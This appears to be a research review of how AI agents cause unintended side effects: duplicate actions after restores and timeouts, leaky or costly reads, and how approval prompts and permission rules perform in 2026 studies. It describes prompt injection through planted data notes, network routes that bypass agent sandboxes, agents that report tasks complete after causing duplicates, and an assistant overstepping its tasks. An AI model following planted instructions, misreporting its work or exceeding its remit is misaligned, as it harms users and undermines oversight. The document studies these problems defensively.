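They tested the example on a simulated bank, using the coding agent Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. This is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicates. But they tried only one model and placed the checkpoint just before the transfer, so the test gives little support to their broader conclusion that agents "inevitably" produce different calls after a restore.

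Results are more encouraging for agents that have not been rewound. Li tested nine recent models on six simulated services. In one version of the test, every service accepted idempotency keys wherever a repeat could do harm. When agents retried a request that was still on its way, they reused the original key 432 times, and none of those retries caused a duplicate. They used a new key twice, once by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates. In another 56 cases, the first request had no key. These agents probably did better than Zheng's restored agent because they could still see their first request and copy its key, while Zheng's agent could not.

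A restored session can also keep that record. In a live test described in *Resume Means Resume* (2026), an agent built with OpenAI's framework charged a customer once, and a new program that loaded the saved session did not charge the customer again. A LangGraph agent, however, repeated a call when someone resumed it twice from the point where it was waiting for approval. After the first approval, the agent ran the tool once. The second approval included an edited decision, but the agent repeated its earlier answer and ran the tool again with the old value.

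Zheng and colleagues also collected complaints about 12 agent frameworks, including duplicate emails sent by CrewAI and repeated charges after retries in the automation tool n8n. They found no framework that guarantees each tool call runs exactly once. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, and little research addresses that question. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found that the works focus more on storing and retrieving that information than on recovery.

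Restoring an agent can also bring back an approval it has already used. Suppose a manager approves one deletion, the agent carries it out, and the agent is then rewound to just after the approval. The agent has the approval again and no record of having used it. A service that checks only whether an approval is genuine may accept it a second time, so the service should keep its own list of used approvals. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service with such a list rejected every reuse.

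### Recognising the same request in different words

One way to keep the key stable is to take the job away from the model. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the request itself:

*k* = hash(agent, type of action, content, time period)

A hash turns any input into a short code, and the same input always gives the same code. If the restored agent writes the same transfer within the same time period, it gets the same key. But the key changes if the content includes a new reference number or the agent rewords an email. A retry just after the period ends also gets a new key, while two identical payments that the user wanted may get the same key if the agent makes them in the same period.

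Zheng and colleagues' proposed remedy, also called ACRFence, compares what the requests mean. It would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that naturally vary between runs, such as reference numbers and times, and look at those that express what the user wants, such as the amount and the recipient. There are three possible results:

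- If the new call is equivalent to a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded response and sends nothing. In the example, the agent would get the bank's original confirmation and Bob would keep $500.
- If the call differs, say because it pays someone else, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier call. The agent may go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch, which separates a deliberate new attempt from an accidental repeat.
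- If the call reuses a spent approval, ACRFence tells the agent so before the call goes out.

Zheng and colleagues did not evaluate an implementation of ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the second model would classify calls correctly. They acknowledge that it could make mistakes and that an attacker could fool it. Some calls look hard for any judge to classify. If the user owes Bob $500 for each of two invoices, the second payment looks like a repeat of the first. ACRFence might then return the old confirmation, and the agent would report a payment it never made.

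The log also can't return a response that never arrived. In the example, the bank's confirmation reached the agent before the crash. If the agent had crashed while waiting for it, the log would contain only the request.

### When a timeout leaves the outcome unknown

An agent can face this problem without a crash or restore. If its post to the team channel times out, the request may have been lost, the post may have gone through and only the confirmation been lost, or the request may still be in transit and take effect later.

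An agent can look in the channel and post again only if the message is missing. This works well when the first request has already taken effect, but badly when it is still on its way. In Li's tests, the six strongest models were told to act exactly once. When a call had taken effect but its confirmation was lost, they created a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, they created one in 56% of runs. They checked, correctly found nothing, and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect.

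Li proves that no amount of checking removes this risk if the service doesn't accept keys. Suppose an agent always completes the task within a time *T* after the timeout when the original request has been lost. It can do so only by sending the request again within that time. Let *λ* be the delay before a change shows up when the agent looks for it, and *δ* the time after the timeout at which the original request takes effect. If

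*δ* > *T* + *λ*,

the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had been lost. So it sends the request again, and the effect happens twice. For an agent that resends within five minutes on a service whose listings lag by one minute, any request that surfaces after more than six minutes causes a duplicate.

Waiting works if the service guarantees a short limit on how late a request can take effect, but Li notes that few do. In the tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking achieved exactly-once execution in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved it in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. Services that accepted keys reached 92% under the same delays, in under a minute.

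Being able to check can even make agents overconfident. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of the calls they could check but not send with a key, and only 13% of those they couldn't check at all. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a person, who in this test always knew the answer. Users also can't rely on the agent's final report, because the agent reported completing the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

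Checking is still much better than retrying blindly. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues combined it with their computed keys and tested it on two simulated office tasks. With frequent faults, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 72% on one task and 76% on the other to 20% on both. The comparison favors their method, because they told the other agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. They also used only one model, with 25 runs per setting. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried did at least as well as one that retried after checking.

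### Choosing whether to ask, wait, retry or stop

Zhu and colleagues built a controller that makes this choice for a whole task, where waiting for one uncertain call may use up the time that another call needs. It keeps a list of every situation that fits what it has seen so far. After each action it works out what response each situation would have produced, and drops those that don't match the response it got:

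*B*ₜ₊₁ = { *f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* in *B*ₜ, and obs(*s*, *a*) = *o* }

Here *B*ₜ is the list at time *t*, *a* is the action, and *o* is the actual response. For each situation *s*, *f*(*s*, *a*) is the situation that follows the action, and obs(*s*, *a*) is the response the controller would expect.

The controller may take an action only if it would cause no new harm, such as a duplicate, in any situation still on the list. An unlikely situation counts as much as a likely one. What the controller may do after a timeout therefore depends on what the service offers:

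| What the service offers | What the controller can do |
|---|---|
| A key that is still valid | Send the request again with the same key |
| No key, but a reliable status check and a known limit on delays | Wait until the limit has passed, check, and retry only if the effect is missing |
| A status check, but no key and no limit on delays | Check for the effect, but not retry just because it is missing |
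| None of these | Continue with unrelated parts of the task, or hand the call to a person |

When several actions pass this test, a planner looks up to six decisions ahead and picks the one most likely to lead to a certified completion, meaning that the task is complete and safe in every situation still on the list. It breaks ties by progress on the task, then by lower cost.

The planner mattered less than the rules about harm. In 37 simulated cases, the full controller and three simpler methods that obeyed the same rules each certified 28 completions. The planner saved four units of simulated fees compared with one of the simpler methods, but took about 9.5 seconds of total computing time, while that method took 0.14 seconds.

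In a second experiment, two small language models proposed the actions while software enforced the rules. The models completed 30 of 58 cases with the planner's advice and 9 of 58 with only the evidence. Zhu and colleagues did not test advice from the simpler methods, which might well have helped as much, since those methods had matched the planner in the first experiment.

All the services were simulated, and the controller had a complete list of how each might respond, including possible delays and the results of future attempts. This is far more information than an agent's user would normally have. If a real service does something not on the list, the controller may detect the contradiction and stop, but it may also approve a harmful retry. In one of the 37 cases, the call had worked but the service offered no way to check. The controller left the case unresolved, which was correct given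 its evidence, and a person would have had to ask the provider.

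## What can go wrong when an agent only reads public data?

An agent that only downloads public data seems to avoid these problems. If a request to the weather archive times out, the agent can resend it without paying twice or posting a second message. In the HTTP standard, Fielding and colleagues call a method "safe" if the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server, and GET is one of the safe methods. They don't expect reasonable use of such a method to cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden.

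But this definition of a safe request covers only what the client asks for, and the server may do more. Most servers log each request, which might eventually fill the disk and make the server fail. A request that follows an advertisement often costs the advertiser money. Both requests still count as safe because the client didn't ask for these side effects. The definition may settle who is to blame, but an agent's user can't tell from it what a request will change.

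### The program that clicked every link

In May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that fetched the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. This could do harm on sites that broke the convention that following a link should not change data. According to Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the blog of the software company 37signals, users of the company's Backpack application soon reported that their pages were disappearing. Web Accelerator had been following links such as "delete this". It ignored Backpack's "Are you sure?" prompt, which was a script in the page. Passwords didn't stop it either, because it ran on the user's own computer and had access to whatever the logged-in user could see.

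*Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005) reported that Google's program skipped links with a question mark in their address, because Google had assumed that links which perform actions would have one. Google's Marissa Mayer conceded that this assumption might be wrong. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded that deletions should technically be buttons rather than links, but added that many sites depart from the standards. Under the current standard, if an address such as "page?do=delete" performs an unsafe action, the site owner must disable that action for GET requests.

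Some sites deliberately change state when someone reads a page. One commenter on the Signal v. Noise post had built systems that lock a record when someone opens it to edit, so that nobody else can open it. A program that fetched every record in advance would lock them all.

An agent that explores a web application with its user's login could delete records just by reading pages, much as Web Accelerator did. The risk is far lower on a public archive, where visitors usually can't delete anything. So an agent that needs only public data should work without the user's other logins. If a read does delete a record, it can be restored only if someone kept a copy.

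### What a request gives away

Even if nothing in the dataset changes, the archive's operator can learn something from each request. Suppose an insurer's agent wants to know whether it was freezing on the day a customer fell. Either of these requests would get the same temperatures from the same public archive (all the details are invented):

| Part of the request | Harmless version | Leaking version |
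|---|---|---|
| Method and path | `GET /daily` | `GET /daily` |
| Parameters | `station=1042&date=2017-02-14` | `station=1042&date=2017-02-14&note=Ingrid-Dahl-hip-fracture` |
| Referer header | None | The address of the insurer's internal page on the claim |

The parameters are the part of the address after the question mark. The agent may have added the note to keep track of its requests. If the archive's software ignores parameters it doesn't recognise, the agent gets the right data and no error, so nobody has a reason to check the request. The Referer header identifies the page where the client found the address, and Fielding and colleagues warn that it can reveal an account name or a confidential internal page.

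Gyawali and colleagues give a worse example, in which generated code puts the user's SSH private key into a request's parameters by mistake. An SSH key is a secret file that lets its holder log in to other machines. (They propose tracking which local files a request's contents came from.)

People other than the archive's staff may also see information in a web address, because servers, browsers and programs that relay requests often log or display addresses. Google (2005) told users in its privacy notice for Web Accelerator that its servers automatically logged their unencrypted web requests, and that an address might contain personal information.

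A client can put the details in the content of a POST request instead, but POST isn't a safe method, so software can't treat repeating the request as harmless. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a new method for this purpose. A QUERY request carries the search in its content, like a POST, but counts as safe, so a client may repeat it after a lost connection. The standard dates from June, and InfoQ (2026), a software news site, expects adoption to take years. QUERY would keep Ingrid Dahl's name out of many logs, but the archive would still receive it.

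Some requests reveal confidential information without containing any private text. If an energy company's agent downloads ten years of wind data for a single hillside, the archive's staff can guess where the company wants to build. Scanning requests for names or keys would not catch this. The agent could download the data for the whole region and pick out the hillside locally, though this puts more load on the archive.

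Nobody can undo a disclosure, even if the archive agrees to delete its log entry, but the user can sometimes limit the harm. Replacing a leaked SSH key makes the old one useless, which prevents harm if nobody has used it yet. There is no such remedy for a customer's leaked medical details.

### When reading costs money

Searching public data can be expensive even when the data is free to read. Google's BigQuery lets users query very large tables, including public datasets. Under the on-demand plan, Google charges for the number of bytes each query processes, with the first tebibyte (TiB, about 1.1 terabytes) free each month, according to Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing*. CostBench's *All Google BigQuery Plans & Pricing*, a price-comparison page, lists the rate after that as $6.25 per TiB. Google bills the account attached to the user's project.

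Suppose an agent's query scans a public table of 2 TiB. The first result looks odd, so the agent adjusts the query and tries again, 40 times in all. If the user has run nothing else that month, the cost is

(40 × 2 − 1) × $6.25 = $493.75

The agent could instead use the first scan to save the relevant data in a table of its own. If that table takes up 50 gibibytes, the other 39 queries process about 1.9 TiB between them, and the cost is

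(2 + 1.9 − 1) × $6.25 ≈ $18

plus a charge for storing the smaller table. The user would get the same answer for less than a twentieth of the price.

CostBench adds that BigQuery doesn't charge for failed queries or for results saved from earlier queries, so an exact repeat may be free. But this wouldn't help an agent that changes its query each time, as a restored agent may.

Cancelling the query afterwards doesn't help, because Google has already done the computing. The user would get the money back only if Google agreed to a refund. Each query may look reasonable by itself, so the user needs to set a limit on the total charge before the agent starts.

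### Quotas and blocked addresses

An agent that only reads public data may still overload a server if it sends thousands of requests. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* says that a client calling a safe method requests no change and so won't create an unnecessary load on the server, which is reasonable for one request. In the debate over Web Accelerator, a commenter on the Signal v. Noise post argued that prefetching could hurt even sites that followed the rules, because some harmless links, such as saved searches, take a lot of computing. He asked whether site owners could handle 20 times their usual traffic overnight.

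Many services set a quota, a maximum number of requests in a given period, and an agent's script can exceed it with a short loop. If an archive allowed 1,000 requests a day, a script that fetched five years of data for 300 stations, with one file per station per year, would need 1,500 requests and stop two-thirds of the way through. If the script then retried every refused request immediately, the archive's operator might mistake the traffic for an attack and block the script's internet address.

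A quota usually resets by itself, so the user loses only time, but a block may last until someone at the archive lifts it. If the whole office shares one internet address, everyone there loses access. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts changes to access in R3, the class for effects that are hard to recover from. So reads that would each count as R0, or no effect, can together have an R3 effect.

As a modest remedy for heavy use, Fielding and colleagues recommend in the standard that automated programs send a contact address in the From header, so that a server's operator can reach the person responsible. An operator who can contact that person has less reason to block the program. The header discloses an email address, but a separate address for the agent would reveal very little.

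### Instructions hidden in the data

The data an agent reads can also contain instructions that the agent follows by mistake, a problem called prompt injection. Suppose the archive's files include volunteers' notes about each station, and one note contains an instruction for any AI system reading it to fetch a certain address with the contents of the user's settings file attached. The language model receives both the note and the user's request as text, and it may follow the note instead of the request.

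The weather script offers some protection because it extracts and sorts the temperatures without showing the notes to the model. But an agent normally has to read a few lines of a file, or its documentation, before it can write such a script. It may also see part of the file in an error message. An attacker could probably plant text more easily in a dataset that accepts public contributions than in the readings of an official archive.

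Waghmare and Sufi examined such attacks in 949 recorded runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The benchmark marked the attacker's goal as achieved in 47 runs, or about 5%. Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action in 29 of these runs, and in 11 of the 29 it was a web read. Software that required human approval only for calls that change something would have let all 11 through.

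Once an agent has read any data, the researchers' software treats every later request that could carry data out as R4, the irreversible class, unless all the request's destinations are on a permitted list. When the researchers applied this rule to the 29 recorded runs, they found that the software would have stopped to ask about the harmful action in every one.

Over 1,209 runs without an attack, the rule would have made the software ask 1,904 times, only nine more than if it had asked only about changes. But 1,112 of those runs came from a benchmark for conversational agents, which probably have little need to fetch web pages. An agent that analyses public data fetches pages constantly. Putting the archive on the permitted list would avoid most of the extra questions, but it wouldn't stop leaks to the archive.

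The 5% figure is not a good estimate for today's agents. The model is well over a year old, and newer ones may resist these attacks better. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, while a real attacker can keep trying until one works. The study also used recordings, so it can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. It does show that an agent can carry out an attacker's instructions without making any call that looks like a change.

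If a user notices the planted text before the agent acts on it, they can undo the damage completely by restoring a checkpoint from before the agent read it, because only the agent's context has changed. But the restored agent will read the same text again unless someone removes it from the data. Once the agent has acted, the remedy depends on what it did. A payment may be refundable, but disclosing the contents of the settings file can't be undone.

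### When the data changes between runs

A weather archive may correct old readings, add late ones or withdraw a faulty station. If the agent reports a high of 38.4 degrees for 2018 on Monday and the archive then recalibrates the station, the same script may return 37.9 on Thursday. Each figure was correct for the data at the time, but a colleague checking Monday's figure can't reproduce it and may suspect the script.

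Fielding and colleagues allow a client to repeat a safe HTTP request because the repeat has the same intended effect on the server, but the response may differ.

The standard lets an agent detect changes through entity tags, short codes that a server can attach to identify each version of a file. If the agent saves the tag with its results, it can later ask the server to send the file only if the tag has changed, so the archive doesn't have to send an unchanged file again. The standard recommends tags where a server can reliably detect changes, but doesn't always require them. Tags also don't protect against deliberate tampering, because the server's operator chooses them.

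Even with a tag, Monday's data can be recovered only if the archive keeps past versions or the agent saved a copy. For the weather task, it is easy to save the downloaded files with their date, and a sandbox can protect the copies like any other local files. For a table of 2 TiB, the agent could keep just the rows it used. That would be enough to repeat the calculation, but not to check whether the agent had chosen the right rows.

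Rewinding the agent to a checkpoint can leave it with a mix of old and new data that never existed in the archive. Suppose the agent downloads the files for 2015 to 2017 on Monday, saves a checkpoint and then crashes. When the user resumes it on Thursday, it downloads 2018 and 2019 from the corrected archive. The five figures come from two versions of the data, so neither version would reproduce the full result. To avoid this, the agent could compare the tags of its saved files with the current ones before it continues, and download any changed files again.

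## How would an approval step work for an analysis of public data?

If the insurer's employee had seen the request to the weather archive before it was sent, they could have removed Ingrid Dahl's name. Gyawali and colleagues propose such a check for NaSh, their shell for plain English. They argue that calls to outside services "cannot easily be sandboxed or undone" and may leak private information. They consider both problems very hard to solve automatically for every kind of call, so the shell would find the calls and gather information about them, and the user would decide whether to send them.

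Most other shells built on language models ask permission before every command. NaSh would run local commands in its sandbox without asking, and ask permission only for calls to outside services. It would restrict these calls to known tools, trace the private data in them, describe them in words and group them into as few prompts as possible. The paper reports no implementation of this approval step and no test with users, so for now the best way to judge it is to work through an example.

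### Finding the calls

The shell has to detect a call before it can ask the user to approve it. One way is to use a tracing tool to record system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel to open files and network connections. But most APIs now use TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, and the program encrypts its request before the kernel gets it. The trace then shows which machine the program contacted and a stream of encrypted bytes, but not the method, path or parameters, which the user needs to judge the call.

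NaSh would let generated code make calls only through a set of accepted tools. Gyawali and colleagues name curl, a command that fetches whatever is at a given address, and requests, a library for Python programs. The shell can read curl's arguments before curl encrypts anything, so a parameter such as `note=Ingrid-Dahl-hip-fracture` would be visible.

Curl is easier to monitor than the requests library because it is a separate program, so the shell can substitute its own version that records the request and waits for approval. The requests library runs inside the generated program, which may also reach the network in other ways, even if it isn't malicious. For example, pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, can load a file from a web address without using requests.

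So the restriction works only if the sandbox closes every other route to the network. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three coding agents for such routes. The built-in tools that fetch web pages in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which host a request is for, but a shell command could still reach an internal host in both agents and in Codex CLI. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but local MCP servers and several kinds of helper command run outside it with the user's full access.

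NaSh's sandbox could block these routes by running the script in a network namespace with no outside connection. The substitute curl would pass each approved request to a helper program outside the namespace, and nothing else in the script could reach the network.

### Tracing what went into a request

To show whether a request contains private data, Gyawali and colleagues suggest information flow control. Software labels each piece of data with its origin and passes the labels on whenever a program copies or combines data. In its simplest form, the rule is

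labels(output) = all the labels of all the inputs

Suppose the insurer's script reads the date of the fall from `claims.csv` and puts it in the address of a request. The date has the label `claims.csv`, so the address gets that label too, and the prompt can warn the user that part of the request came from that file. The prompt could give a similar warning if the script put the user's SSH key in a parameter by mistake. The key would keep its label even if the script first converted it into a form that a search for keys would miss.

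To apply the rule, the shell needs information about which files each command reads. NaSh would get this from annotations, short descriptions that someone writes once for each command. Vasilakis and colleagues wrote a library of these for PaSh, but its purpose was to identify which commands can safely work on several pieces of their input at once. If PaSh lacks information about a command, it runs the command as usual, and the user only loses some speed. A privacy check, however, would have to treat an unknown command's output as possibly containing any file the command could have read, and a prompt that lists the user's whole home folder isn't useful.

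Tracing a command as it runs can fill some of these gaps. A tracing tool can't read an encrypted request, but it can record which files the command opens. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, by Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, describes a tool called try that does this. In one example, it traces a text search and lists, in order, the search program, a system library and the two files searched. The record can't show how much of a file ended up in a request, so a command that opens ten files and uses one will produce ten labels.

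Labels on files also don't cover private information that was never in a file. If the insurer's employee typed the customer's name into the instructions, the model may write it into the script as fixed text. The approval prompt would then correctly show that no local file contributed to the request. To catch this, the shell would have to label the user's instructions as a source too.

A script can also leak information through its choice of requests. If it downloads the data for Bergen only when a confidential file mentions Bergen, the download reveals that the file mentions Bergen, even if nothing in the address was copied from the file. The shell would have to label the decision as well as the address.

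### Describing a request in words

A user asked to approve `GET /daily?station=1042&date=2017-02-14` may not know what it does. Gyawali and colleagues suggest using data mining to find the relevant part of the API's documentation and combining it with the request. If the documentation explains that `/daily` returns one station's readings for one day, the prompt could describe the request as "Get the readings from station 1042 for 14 February 2017".

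This seems safer than asking the model that wrote the script, which might describe the script's intended behaviour rather than its actual behaviour. But documentation covers only the parameters that the service recognises, so a description based on the archive's documentation could leave out the `note` parameter with Ingrid Dahl's name, the only part of the request that leaks information. The shell should display any part of a request that it can't match to the documentation.

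A plain file archive may not have a list of operations. The shell would then have to rely on the folder and file names and any explanatory file the archive provides.

### How many prompts does the weather script need?

A prompt for every call would soon tire the user, so NaSh would batch the prompts. When the script reaches a call, the shell skips it and any code that depends on its result, then runs whatever else it can. It prompts the user only when nothing more can run without a call. The idea draws on external synchrony, which lets a program continue while its output waits, and on out-of-order execution, in which a computer runs steps as soon as their inputs are ready.

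Gyawali and colleagues take the weather script from the PaSh paper as their example and claim that it would need a single prompt for "all four API calls". They don't list the four calls, and the script makes many more. Vasilakis and colleagues put two curl commands inside a loop that runs once for each of the five years from 2015 to 2019. Here `$base` is the archive's address and `$y` is the year:

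| Call | Address | Source of the address | Number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a year's index | `$base/$y` | The script itself | 5 |
| Download a data file | `$base/$y/` and a file name | That year's index | One for each file, with thousands of files a year |

If each index lists 3,000 files, the script makes 5 + 5 × 3,000 = 15,005 calls. The address of every data file depends on an earlier response, because the script can't know the file names until it has the index. NaSh's method would therefore go as follows:

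1. The shell reaches the request for the 2015 index and skips it. The remaining commands for that year all work on the index or on the files it lists, so the shell skips them too.
2. The shell moves on to 2016, since the year comes from the script. It skips that index request and the commands after it, and does the same for the other three years.
3. With nothing left to run, the shell asks the user about the five index requests together.
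4. If the user approves, the indexes arrive and the script extracts the file names. The shell skips the 15,000 downloads and asks about them together.
5. If the user approves again, the files arrive and the script works out the five temperatures.

So the script needs two prompts if the user is to see every address before approving it. To keep it to two, the shell must wait for the complete indexes in step 4. The commands in a shell pipeline run at the same time, so the first file names reach the download command while the rest of the index is still arriving. Without the wait, the shell would prompt the user about a few files at a time.

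The same reasoning gives the number of prompts for any script. Put each call in a round:

round(*c*) = 1, if the request *c* doesn't depend on any earlier response

round(*c*) = 1 + the highest round among the calls whose responses *c* depends on, otherwise

If the user must see each exact request, the number of prompts equals the highest round number. In the weather script, the index requests are in round 1 and the downloads are in round 2. A message to the team channel would be in round 3 because its text contains the temperatures.

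Using some public data services would take far more prompts. Suppose a service returns 100 records at a time, and each page of results contains a code for requesting the next. Fetching 4,000 records takes 40 requests, and since each depends on the page before it, batching would still produce 40 prompts. If the service used page numbers, the script could fetch the first page, read the total and request the other 39 pages together, with two prompts.

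Batching also depends on the model writing a script, as it does in NaSh. If a model instead reads each response before choosing the next call, each call is in its own round.

### Running ahead of an unapproved call

Some code is unsafe to run while a call is waiting for approval. Suppose a script downloads this year's data and then deletes last year's file. The deletion doesn't use anything from the download, so the shell might delete the old file before the user decides whether to allow the download. If the user refuses, they have neither file. NaSh could restore the old file from its stash, but the user would have to notice that it was missing.

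Lamprou and colleagues have built much of what the shell would need to handle files here. Their tool, try, can keep a command's file changes in a separate layer, let later commands see them, and discard them all if the order turns out to be wrong. They tested it on five benchmarks that process text and timetable data and compile programs. They checked the results by hand and repeated the runs, and confirmed that try had found all the real dependencies between commands. The benchmarks took 1.0 to 1.7 times as long with try as without it. These results are encouraging for local files, but they don't show how well the shell could run ahead of a call to an outside service.

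### Approving calls in advance

The weather script could manage with one prompt before the downloads if the user approved a rule instead of a list of addresses. The script puts the archive's address and the year in front of every file name, so the user can know the form of each address before the indexes arrive. A rule for this task might allow the script to:

- read from this archive, and only from the folders for 2015 to 2019;
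- download only compressed files that appear in the indexes it has just fetched;
- download at most 20,000 files and 100 GB;
- send no login and nothing from the user's own files;
- do all this only until the current task ends.

The shell would hold back any request outside these limits and ask for separate approval. The limits on files and data would also stop a faulty loop from overloading the archive.

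Approving in advance is reasonable here because the part of the address that the user hasn't seen comes from the archive and goes straight back to it. The archive learns which files the user wants but no other private information. Approving a rule for requests that contain values from a customer list would be much riskier, because the part the user hasn't seen would then contain customer data that could leak.

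The shell should check each finished address against the rule, even though the script appears to guarantee the right form. The script separates the columns of the index at spaces, but xargs, the command that passes the file names to curl, also splits text at tabs. If a file name contained a tab, xargs would split it into two addresses, and the second would not begin with the archive's address. An official archive is unlikely to publish such a name, but the script uses FTP without encryption, so someone who controls part of the network between the user and the archive could add one to the index.

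Claude Code offers a coarser form of advance approval. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a user can have the sandbox give a command a placeholder instead of a real password or key. A proxy inserts the real value only in requests to hosts that the user has allowed. By default, commands inside the sandbox run without a prompt, with some exceptions. A list of allowed hosts would not by itself limit the script to five folders or 100 GB.

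The user could also test the script before approving any calls. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) describes a tool that reruns a shell script whenever its author saves a change and keeps the script's changes to files in a sandbox. Horowitz and Heer point out that no sandbox can simulate requests to arbitrary hosts, because it can't predict the responses. For these requests, they propose that the tool stop and show the user what the script is about to send. The user could then approve the request, correct the script, or type in the response they expect so that the script can continue without sending anything.

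In the weather task, the user could supply a short index with two invented file names and a little data that includes a bogus 999 reading. If the script failed to filter out that reading, the user would see the mistake before the script contacted the archive. The index wouldn't contain the real file names, so the user would still have to approve the actual downloads later.

Horowitz and Heer have not tested this proposal. Seven experienced shell users tried ShellVis and liked it, but its sandbox handled only changes to files. Only one of them, a system administrator, raised the need to handle other effects and suggested substituting an assumed result, much as Horowitz and Heer do.

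### A poor prompt and a better one

Suppose the user has approved the five index requests, and the shell now has to ask about the 15,000 downloads. A poor prompt might look like this:

> Allow curl to access the network? (15,000 requests)
>
> Yes / No / Always allow

The user can't tell where the requests will go, what they contain or how much data will arrive. "Always allow" is worse, because it would also cover any later script that uses curl, including one that leaks an SSH key. The user would learn more from a list of all 15,000 addresses, but hardly anyone would read it.

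A better prompt for the same batch might be:

> Download 15,000 files from the US government's public weather archive?
>
> - Purpose: to find the highest temperature of each year from 2015 to 2019
> - Files: all the compressed files in the five indexes, 3,000 for each year
> - Size: 82 GB, or nearly two hours on this connection
> - Sent to the archive: the addresses of the files, with no login and no data from your own files
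> - Addresses outside the five folders: none
>
> Download all / Download 2015 only / Show the addresses / Cancel

The shell could produce most of this from information it already has. It would take the purpose from the user's instructions and the line about what the archive receives from the labels. Indexes of this kind normally list each file's size, so the shell can add up the sizes before any download starts.

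The size of the download may matter more to this user than anything else in the prompt. The five years of data came to 82 GB when Vasilakis and colleagues tested the script. Their whole run took 44 minutes, but they fetched the data from another machine on the same fast network. At 100 megabits per second, the download alone would take about 1.8 hours. A user who knows this in advance might try one year first, and would then discover a missing filter after downloading only a fifth of the data.

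The prompt can't reveal the missing filter itself, so the user would still have to check the results. It is also unclear whether people would read even the better prompt carefully.

### Later work by NaSh's authors

Konstantinos Kallas, who co-wrote NaSh, also worked on try, which has its own approval step. The tool runs a command, lists the files that the command added, changed or deleted, and asks whether to apply the changes. The user can inspect the changes and accept only some of them, and the default answer is no. This works only for files, because a request to an outside service would already have gone out by the time the user is asked. Lamprou and colleagues list an option that cuts off a command's network access, but none that asks the user to approve individual requests.

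On his project page, Kallas lists PaSh, try and a related project on running shell scripts out of order, but no implementation of NaSh. This is weak evidence that none exists, since he warns there that he doesn't update the page often.

Researchers elsewhere are studying the wider question of how agents should ask for permission. The Security and Privacy Research Lab at the University of Washington lists a survey of 21 proposed permission systems for agents. It also lists Janus, a framework that its researchers used to evaluate six designs for assistants that help users manage an agent's permissions.

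## Do people refuse the calls they should refuse?

A good prompt protects users only if they read it and refuse the calls that shouldn't go out. Several studies from 2026 measured how often people do this during errands, office work and coding, but not when analyzing public data.

### Supervising an overeager assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's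 private messages.

The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- With per-action approval, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- With automated review, a language model had judged each action beforehand. It let eight through, and 44 people decided on the other ten.
- With their own rules, 35 people first chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

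| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who decided on every action, at about eight seconds each, still let 40% of the unwanted ones through.

The 5.7-percentage-point gap between per-action approval and automated review is a difference in raw rates. Yan reports no adjusted test of it, and with groups this small it could easily be chance. The gap also doesn't compare people with a model, because people made the final decision on the unwanted actions in both groups. The automated reviewer referred ten actions to the person, including all seven unwanted ones. If the software had refused those ten instead of asking, it would have blocked the seven unwanted actions but also three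 that the user needed, including the ride to the airport.

Some of the seven unwanted actions don't look like serious mistakes. In the per-action group, 88% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Without that action, the blocking rates would be 68% for per-action approval and 60% for automated review. But about a third of the per-action group also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and a similar share let it read their bank transactions. A fifth let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

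### Rules that mostly said "ask me first"

In Yan's test, written rules did worse than per-action approval, even though rules don't get tired or distracted. After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people with per-action approval and 14.5 points less than people with automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which raise the chance that a difference looks real by luck.

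The rules did little because they settled few decisions. The 35 participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules. They faced 245 unwanted actions in total. Their rules blocked 31, allowed 15, and prompted them to decide on the other 199. They explicitly approved 133 of those, which made up most of the 148 unwanted actions that the assistant carried out.

At these prompts, people approved 67% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the per-action group and 46% in the automated-review group. Yan can't say why, but selection may explain part of the difference, since people who had chosen "Never" for some kind of action didn't see prompts for it. Selection can't explain why 60% of all unwanted actions went ahead under the rules, compared with 40% under per-action approval.

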